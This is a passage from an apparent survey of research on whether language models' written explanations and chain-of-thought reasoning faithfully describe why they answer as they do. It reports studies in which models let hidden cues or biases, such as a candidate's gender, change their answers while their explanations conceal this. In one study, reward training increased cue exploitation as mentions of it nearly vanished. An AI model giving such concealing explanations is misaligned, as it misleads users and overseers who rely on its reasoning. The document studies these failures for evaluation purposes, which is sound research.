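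The fact that some explanations clearly helped is not evidence that they were faithful. The most helpful ones mostly came from an outside model, which had no access to how the tested model reached its predictions. The tested models' own explanations did not describe their predictions either. Every example was a question the model had got wrong, so the researchers told it the correct answer and had it explain that answer, which it had not chosen.

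Dhaini and colleagues also used two automatic measures of faithfulness to select among the models' own explanations. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations raised accuracy by only about one point on average compared with choosing at random. Selecting with one of the measures raised Llama 70B's accuracy in mathematics by 37 points but lowered Mistral's by 40. The two measures disagreed about roughly half of the explanations.

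## Tests that reveal false explanations

Researchers cannot directly test whether a written explanation is true of the model, so they can only look for signs that it is false. Different tests detect different signs, so two measures of faithfulness can disagree about half of a model's explanations.

An attribution is easier to check than a written explanation, because a researcher can delete the highest-scoring word and measure how much the output changes. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, point out that this works because every score belongs to one part of the input, whereas a sentence often includes words that aren't in the input. Even when the words are in the input, deleting them doesn't test what the sentence claims. If a model explains a label by writing "A woman is a person", deleting "woman" from the input may well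 change the label. That would show that the label depends on the word, but not that the model used the fact that women are people.

A judge's approval doesn't help either, whether the judge is a person or another language model, because it measures only plausibility.

### Contradictory explanations

The test that assumes least looks for pairs of explanations that can't both be right. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for such pairs in the explain-then-predict model with attention, which writes an explanation of an e-SNLI sentence pair and then predicts the label from that text alone. They kept each premise and varied the hypothesis:

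1. Take the model's explanation for a test pair.
2. Have a program write statements that contradict it. The program deletes a "not", or moves the content into a phrase typical of another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give the premise and a contradictory statement to a second network, trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the new hypothesis and check whether it writes exactly the contradictory statement.

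One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. The model labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" an entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." But it labelled "The guy is outside" a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers read 100 of these and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. That suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, a success rate of about 4.5 per cent. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three separate attempts and found none.

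A contradiction shows that the explanations, the model's reasoning or both are faulty, but it doesn't show which. If a model detects a dog in a photo when it answers one question but misses it when it answers another, both explanations can be faithful, and the fault is in how the model recognizes dogs. The snowboarding example probably shows faulty reasoning too, because this model bases its label on the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding led to the wrong label. If a predict-then-explain model produced the same pair, the explanations, the reasoning or both could be faulty.

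The 4.5 per cent is a minimum, since the program made only simple changes and counted only exact matches. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), Jang, Majumder and colleagues used knowledge bases to improve the search. They found that models with better explanations did not necessarily contradict themselves less, and that supplying background knowledge reduced contradictions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a similar test for large language models that reason before they answer. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, and gives a different argument each time. The arguments can't have determined the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful on the whole, but still not entirely.

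None of these searches can catch a model that gives the same false reason every time, because its explanations never contradict each other.

### Inserted words

Atanasova and colleagues get round this by inserting a word or short phrase into the input. If the prediction changes, they know the insertion caused it, and they check whether the new explanation mentions it. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the label to "contradiction", which is correct, but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

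To find insertions that change predictions, the researchers trained a language model to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. They tried four positions in each input, with four candidates for each position. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four explanation models, all built on the small language model T5-base. The models differed in whether one network produced both the prediction and the explanation or two networks produced them separately, and in whether the explanation depended on a label. The table gives the range across the four models, with both kinds of insertion. In the ComVE dataset, the task is to find which of two sentences violates common sense.

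| Dataset | An insertion changed the prediction | Explanation omitted it, among those cases | Explanation omitted it, among all test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

None of the four designs was consistently more faithful than the others. This counts against the hope that explanations would be more faithful if one network wrote them before a separate network made the prediction. But the predicting network in these tests also received the original input, so it could have made its predictions without using the explanation.

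The search made many attempts on each input and needed only one failure, so the last column does not estimate how many of a model's explanations are false, and more attempts would raise its figures. The test also assumes that an inserted word that changes the prediction is a reason for the new prediction. The inserted word may instead have shifted the model's focus to other words, and an explanation that named those words would be true. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not test it. They did check 800 explanations by hand for paraphrases of the inserted words and found none.

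They also ran a test in the opposite direction, which turns an explanation into a new input. If the stated reason was enough for the prediction, the model should make the same prediction from it. Given the sentences "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", a model correctly chose the second as absurd and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the sentence about giraffes with this explanation, the model chose the explanation as the absurd sentence. Between 23 and 40 per cent of ComVE explanations failed this test. The method needs rules for turning explanations into inputs, and the researchers could not write any for CoS-E.

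### A graded version, and an explanation that passes one test and fails another

A model can pass the inserted-word test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the input always includes the inserted word. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this fault, and also that the test counts only changes in the top label. It can therefore count a shift in a label's probability from 49 to 51 per cent but miss a much larger one from 1 to 49 per cent.

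They therefore measure the size of the shift. If P(y) is the probability of label y before the insertion and Q(y) is the probability after it, the total variation distance is

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In one pair, the premise is that three people ride in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0 to 4.9 per cent and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6 to 94.4 per cent, which gives a distance of 0.70. The explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", mentions the inserted word. After many insertions, the researchers compute the correlation between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The correlation is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than others.

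The toy review scorer shows how the two versions can disagree. It gives "The movie was long." a score of 0. The test inserts one word at a time before "movie", and two hypothetical programs explain each new score. Program A quotes the whole review as its reason. Program B names the phrase that triggered a rule, or states that no rule applied. Because the scorer returns a number instead of probabilities, the change in score replaces the distance.

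| Inserted word | Change in score | A mentions the word | B mentions the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| nice | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| French | 0 | yes | no |
| old | 0 | yes | no |

The original test uses only the rows for "good" and "nice", where the score changed, and both programs pass. On the graded test, B's correlation is 0.99, but A fails because its explanations mention every word and so don't show which ones mattered.

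A false explanation can also score well on the graded test. A third program might write "The score is 0.6 because reviewers who use the word 'good' are sincere", and do the same for "nice". It mentions the same words as B, so its correlation is also 0.99, and it never contradicts itself. But its explanations are false, because the scorer has no rule about sincerity. Siegel and colleagues accept that their measure ignores how an explanation uses a word.

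They applied both versions to Llama 2, a family of open language models. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion weights, when it explained its answers after giving them. ECQA is a set of commonsense questions.

| Dataset | Original test: explanations that omit an influential word | Graded test: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.17 |

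ECQA has the best result on the original test and the worst on the graded one. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affect the prediction.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) found that a correlation is itself biased towards short explanations when influential words are rare. Most random insertions have little effect, and on ComVE only 1.4 per cent changed the label chosen by Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion weights. Mentioning an unimportant word then lowers the correlation more than omitting an important one. To correct for this, the researchers ask each model for explanations of several lengths and record how often they mention influential and uninfluential words. They combine the results into a score from 0.5, for explanations with no information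 about which words mattered, to 1.

### Hidden cues

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested causes that a model ought not to rely on, which would worry users more than an arbitrary inserted adjective. They added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or examples in which the right answer was always option A, and had the models reason step by step before answering. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models gave other grounds in their written reasoning and did not mention the cues.

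Newer models are trained to reason at length, which might have made their reasoning more honest. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of them with six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that concealed a cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When further training rewarded models for exploiting cues, they did so more often but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

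Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open models from nine families, with between 7 billion and 685 billion weights. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with and without the cues, and in 10,276 cases a cue changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. The share was 53.9 per cent when the cue was a user's suggestion and 35.5 per cent when it appealed to consistency.

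A simple keyword search found an acknowledgement of the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks models recognise the cue's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The answers may also omit it simply because they are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the cue.

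These percentages depend on which person or method judges whether a text acknowledges a cue. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For cues in which the user suggests an answer, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The gap between the 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and the 89.9 per cent for its successor is too large for the choice of judge to explain alone, but smaller differences between studies mean little.

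The test also assumes that a faithful account must mention the cue. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise the cue as an influence, and so shouldn't be expected to mention it. That is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but the explanation still omits what changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. An answer usually has several causes, and an explanation that correctly names only some of them is incomplete rather than false. But it can still mislead. If a user's suggestion changed the model's answer, a reader who sees only the scientific arguments will trust the answer too much.

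### Changes to a concept

Planted cues show what a model does with prompts that someone has tampered with. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests ordinary questions by changing facts already in them. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to compare two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations for both versions cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

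To do this at scale, the researchers have another language model list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one of them changed. They then compare two numbers for each concept. Its effect is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the change:

D = Σ Q(y) × ln(Q(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the share of trials with answer y for the original question, and Q(y) is the share for the altered one. The other number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

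In the nursing example, the share of answers that favoured candidate A rose from 26 to 70 per cent after the swap, so the effect of gender is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The explanations of the original question cited character and skills 85 per cent of the time, age 62 per cent and gender never. If age and "character and skills" each have an effect of 0.05, the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cited them is about −0.97, because the explanations left out gender, the only concept with a large effect.

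However, a correlation ignores how frequent the mentions are overall. If the explanations cited gender in 20 per cent of cases and each of the others in 10 per cent, the correlation would be 1, although four in five explanations would omit gender, the main influence.

Running a model hundreds of times for every version of every question takes a lot of computation, so Matton and colleagues use fewer runs and pool the results statistically, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to expose social bias, some explanations left out the influence of bias, and others left out the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. These findings are more useful than a single score, because a hospital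 that knows which facts a model's explanations tend to leave out can check those facts itself.

The method depends on changing one concept without affecting the rest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried it on descriptions of breast cancer patients and got altered descriptions that were medically inconsistent. They also object that changing one concept at a time can't show whether an explanation describes how concepts work together.

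### The objection that the tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes what happened inside the model, but the tests only compare the model's outputs with each other. A model could compute its answer and its explanation by separate processes and still produce outputs that match. They conclude that the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

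As evidence, they ran eight existing tests and a measure of their own on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Results varied widely between tests. For the smallest Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, pass rates ranged from 1 per cent on a hidden-cue test to 65 per cent on an inserted-word test. For GPT-2, several tests gave pass rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because changes to the text hardly affect this weak model's answers.

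Their own measure, CC-SHAP, does not alter the input by inserting words or cues. It compares which parts of the input matter for the answer with which parts matter for the explanation:

1. Compute the Shapley value of each input token for the answer, and scale the values so that their sizes add up to 1.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the input tokens contribute in the same proportions to both and 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

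Average CC-SHAP scores on e-SNLI ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so on this measure the answers and explanations had little in common. Chat models mostly scored higher than their base versions. CC-SHAP agreed more with the inserted-word test than with any other. It takes about four minutes per example, and its results depend on how the analyst hides tokens, as in other uses of Shapley values.

Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a step closer to the model's workings, but still a measure of self-consistency. It assumes that a faithful explanation must draw on the input in the same way as the answer, which is doubtful. A true explanation of the toy scorer's output for "The movie was good, it was actually nice." is that the scorer ignores "good" when "nice" is present. A model needs the word "good" in the input to write this explanation, even though deleting it would not affect the score.

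Siegel and colleagues replied in their 2024 paper that the tests do reveal something about the model's reasoning. If inserting a word changes the probabilities of the labels, the prediction depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect this dependence. They add that looking inside the model does not guarantee a better test. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had used activations to detect when a model gives an answer that it represents internally as false. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found that this method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

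The reply is convincing when an explanation fails a test. GPT-3.5 prefers a female nurse, and an explanation that never mentions gender conceals that preference, whatever happens inside the network. But the objection is right that passing a test doesn't establish faithfulness, as the program with its theory of sincere reviewers shows. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass their own tests perfectly and still write unfaithful explanations.

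Some researchers now look inside the model as well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follow ideas through a language model's layers at each token of its reasoning, then train a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. But the classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can't fully replace the tests that supply the labels.

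### Stronger models and the loss of signal

Results conflict on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. In the largest comparison, Siegel and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models by inserting words into their inputs. Within each family, larger models were more faithful, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend with size. Mayne and colleagues report that larger models were less faithful in the concept test of Matton and colleagues.

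In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) also found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, but they measured whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and checked whether the answer changed. An unchanged answer suggests that the model ignored the reasoning. A strong model can often answer an easy question without writing anything down, so it will tend to fail this test. The two results are compatible because the model's explanation might still correctly name the words that affected its answer, which is what the inserted-word test measures.

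Siegel and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting the favourable trend. Their tasks involve common sense, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people approve of. The trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to conceal its reasons.

Mayne and colleagues describe a problem with most of these tests that they call the vanishing signal. A hidden-cue test is informative only when the cue changes the answer, and a search for contradictions is informative only when the model contradicts itself. As models improve, they make fewer of these mistakes, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company states that it has no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

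In Young's study, cues still changed the answer in more than a quarter of the runs that contained one, so hidden-cue tests can still reveal false explanations. Concept tests should stay useful for longer, because a model can answer well and still give some weight to a candidate's gender. But once a model resists every cue, a hidden-cue test cannot detect whether its explanations of ordinary, correct answers are false. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, which works even if the model makes no mistakes.

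## Whether explanations help predict what the model will do

An accurate description of what a model responds to should let a reader predict how the model will respond to other inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that describes itself as refusing requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If this description is accurate, a developer can foresee that the model will wrongly refuse a question about bomb disposal and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word.

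To measure this, researchers have an observer predict the model's outputs, first without the explanation and then with it. The observer can be a person or another language model. The difference is the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Subtracting the observer's accuracy without explanations is necessary because many outputs are easy to guess. If an observer correctly predicts 95 per cent of a film-review classifier's outputs with explanations and 94 per cent from the reviews alone, the explanations have added almost nothing.

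### Explanations that give away the answer

An observer can also succeed because the explanation states the output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85 per cent of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and 97 per cent of those in e-SNLI. A good explanation usually makes the answer obvious, so leakage is not a fault in itself, but it hides whether the rest of the explanation helped.

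Their correction computes the gain separately for leaking explanations and for the others, then averages the two:

LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Those 90 raise the number of correct predictions from 63 to 90, a gain of 0.30. The other ten lower it from 7 to 5, a gain of −0.20. The overall gain is 0.25, but the adjusted gain, the average of the two groups' gains, is only 0.05.

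Hase and colleagues used a small language model, T5, as the observer. They compared human explanations with those from four designs. The table gives accuracy in per cent and LAS in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | CoS-E: accuracy | CoS-E: LAS | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 | 98.4 | 4.3 |
| One network, which explains the answer it chose | 92.3 | −1.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
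| One network, which explains without being given its answer | 81.1 | −7.1 | 93.7 | −15.8 |
| Two networks, the second answering with the first one's explanation | 82.2 | 3.8 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| Two networks, with an explanation for every possible answer | 88.5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 6.7 |

On CoS-E, explanations from the network that explained its chosen answer let the observer predict more outputs than human explanations did, but their adjusted gain was slightly negative because they revealed the answer and otherwise helped little. The adjustment has a weakness, because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight however small one of them is. If 97 per cent of explanations leak, the remaining 3 per cent determine half the score.

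When people rated the same explanations, leakage predicted their ratings better than LAS did. This is more evidence that human approval is a poor guide to how much an explanation reveals about a model.

### Predicting the answer to a similar question

Mayne and colleagues avoid most of the leakage problem by having the observer predict the answer to a different question. The observer already knows the original answer, so an explanation that repeats it adds nothing. The test works as follows:

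1. A language model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This is the counterfactual input.
3. A second language model, the predictor, reads the original question, the answer and the new question. It predicts how the first model will answer the new question.
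4. The predictor makes another prediction with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Using existing records avoids inconsistent cases like those the concept test produced, such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after the age of 40. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Only five of the datasets contain real cases, because the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the dilemmas.

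The score divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of predictors' errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 27 per cent. Equal gains in accuracy can therefore give different NSGs. Explanations by Claude Opus 4.5 and by Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, both raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, but NSG was 28 per cent for Claude and 24 per cent for Qwen, because predictors made fewer errors about Claude without explanations.

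Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading ones of January 2026, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. NSG ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. No model could score 100 per cent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. By running two of the models repeatedly, the researchers estimated that their highest possible scores were 78 and 91 per cent. Both actually scored about 35 per cent.

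For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation addressed to the user improved predictions more than the chain of thought did, although the chain of thought was on average more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the important factors are harder to find in the longer text.

### Explanations that mislead

Averages hide some bad failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The share was about 15 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between 6 and 9 per cent for most of the large ones. This count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway, so the explanations did not cause every error.

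In one version of the trolley problem, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than steering into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. The stated principle doesn't explain why both models chose the option that killed the men each time. A reader who believed it would have wrongly predicted that the car would stay on course in the second version, although each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

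In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation cited mainly her job and didn't mention race or marital status. But the model made the opposite prediction for a Black, divorced executive whose details were otherwise identical. Because both features changed, the case can't show which of them mattered.

Such cases were not typical of the income questions. Changes to race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common. The clearest effect was in the breast cancer data, where misleading explanations were 1.8 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts, rather than concealing a bias. But the moral dilemmas had by far the lowest average score, 6 per cent, compared with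 43 per cent for diabetes. Explanations by Gemma 3 12B made predictions about the dilemmas worse, with an NSG of −30 per cent.

### Whether models explain themselves better than others can

A higher score doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model's reasons. Predictors tend to assume that a difference between two questions will change the model's answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without an explanation, and 12 to 20 per cent with one. Any sensible defence of the first answer might have made them less likely to expect a change.

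To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
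| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations borrowed from other models gave about nine-tenths of the same gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

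The remaining tenth could have several causes. One may be that most of these models write out their reasoning first and can consult it when they explain themselves. This can't be the whole cause, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason this way and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

The outside model was also explaining its own decision, which it may have made for other reasons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had been there for less than three years, and Claude emphasised her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual record she had stayed longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other one. This shows that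 the explanations contain information about a particular model, but an outsider who had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might have explained the model just as well.

An explanation can be a good guide to a model's other answers even if the model can't observe its own computation. For example, GPT-5.2 may generally associate a short time in a job with leaving it. That tendency could shape the answer and, separately, the explanation. The explanation would then help predict other answers shaped by the same tendency.

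### What successful prediction leaves open

Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. For example, the toy review scorer's outputs always match those of a program that returns the highest score it finds. An explanation describing that program would let an observer predict the scorer perfectly, but would misdescribe how the scorer works. Simulatability gain can't detect this error because it measures behaviour, as do the inserted-word and hidden-cue tests.

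The results also depend on the predictor. The two strongest predictors in the study gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12, because the stronger ones could already predict more without them. All five were language models, and people may use explanations differently. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues describe Hong and Roth's findings as positive.

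A more serious limit is that the test uses yes-or-no questions about tables. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a similar test for written passages, which keeps the passage the same and changes the question. When Mayne and colleagues tried their own method on short stories designed to expose social bias, the NSG was only 9 per cent for one model and 3 per cent for another.

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reports a worse result for open-ended prompts. It studied unusual behaviour and mistakes by two Qwen models, one small and one very large, and gave the models' explanations to five simulators, including Claude Opus 4.8. The simulators predicted no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. A likely reason is that an open-ended prompt has no short list of features that could matter. A patient's record has only about ten, so an explanation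 that names the main ones greatly narrows the possibilities.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

Ordinary training affects how much a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. NSG was flat or fell while the model learned from general text, then rose as it learned to follow instructions and reason, reaching 34 per cent in the final version of the largest model. Several groups have tried to train models directly to give faithful explanations.

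The most obvious training signal is whether the observer predicts the model's output correctly. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training a model and its observer together, with a penalty for leakage. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had more success with models of up to 235 billion weights. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and have a simulator read the model's reasoning and predict what the model would answer if the cue were removed. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say that the cue influenced its answer. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and misleading reasoning less likely.

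The score for cues combines how often the simulator detects a real influence and how often it correctly finds none. Training raised this score by 35 points. Accuracy rose by only 2 points when the test used related questions instead of cues, even though about a quarter of the predictions had typically been wrong before training. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it, so the models seem mainly to have learned to admit a particular kind of influence.

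Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, build the correct explanations from feature attributions. They hide each word of a text in turn and measure how far the probability of the model's label falls:

influence of word w = P(label | full text) − P(label | text with w hidden)

The training target is the word that most influences the prediction. The model learns to name this word, hide it, or replace it with one that should reverse the prediction. An explanation passes the test if editing the text accordingly changes the model's label. These are the pass rates, in per cent, for Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, before and after training.

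| Explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14 → 26 | 18 → 30 | 19 → 28 |
| Hide the word | 11 → 20 | 32 → 31 | 15 → 27 |
| Replace the word | 30 → 60 | 24 → 19 | 5 → 42 |

Including a smaller version of the model raised 15 of 18 pass rates. Training on the correct labels for the same tasks did not have this effect. The rates remain low partly because a single word often can't change the label, so even a true explanation can fail.

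For the first two kinds of explanation, the researchers hid words both to choose the training targets and to grade the answers, so training should improve results on that test. The gain is still an achievement, because the model has to pick the word in a new text without trying each one. Transfer between kinds of explanation is better evidence. A model trained only to name influential words also became better at changing its own label by replacing them. For at least one kind, the gains extended to tasks outside the training data and to explanations of several words. But all this training concerns which words matter, and the models did not learn to state a reason.

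In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or a biased hint into a question. For example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", and the model's view of Jordan's motive may change from helpfulness to taking credit. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The model writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

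The measure of success was the correlation between an insertion's influence on the model's answer and its mention in the explanation. For random words, this correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen 3, each with about eight billion weights. The reported correlations for hints are higher, at 0.66 and 0.61, and reach 0.69 on datasets outside the training data. However, these three figures need confirmation, because the paper gives the same ones for a different experiment, in which models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Models from that experiment could often detect an influence but still left it out of their explanations.

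Learning about random words helped Llama slightly with hints (correlation 0.18) but didn't help Qwen. Learning about hints didn't help either model with random words. This suggests that the models learned little about influence in general.

Another problem is that training changes the model. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential before training and kept those labels throughout. They acknowledge that the trained model's answers may have drifted towards the labels, which would raise the correlation even if the explanations had not improved. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used the original answers or new ones. If the test used the original answers, a high score shows that the explanations fit the model before training, which is of little use to someone relying on the trained model.

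G-TEx (2025), by Shuzhou Yuan, Jingyi Sun and colleagues, is part of Sun's thesis. It instead guides the generation of the explanation by adding highlighted parts of the input. The highlights provide some evidence about what influenced the prediction, but the text can inherit their errors, just as prose written from SHAP scores can inherit errors in the scores. Such a method will also tend to do well on tests that look for influential words, since the highlights supply those words.

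A better check on any of these methods is a test that was not used in training. *Would this change your answer?* used such a test, simulatability, to judge models trained on explanations of their own behaviour. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed the model's behaviour, and many were wrong.

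## Translating a network's internal activity into words

A model that explains its own prediction generates the explanation as it does any other text, by continuing the text it was given. Another approach is to record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and have a second model describe them in words. For example, a doctor could ask a medical model why it predicted heart disease, and the model would reply with its own account. A researcher could instead record the activations at one layer while the model processes the patient's record, and have a second model write a paragraph describing them.

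The second model usually sees neither the prompt nor the answer, so its description may include something absent from the target model's output, such as signs that the target model has detected a test. But the second model is also a language model and can generate false descriptions. An activation also covers only one layer and one token, so even an accurate description of it leaves much of the prediction unexplained.

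### Labels for neurons and features

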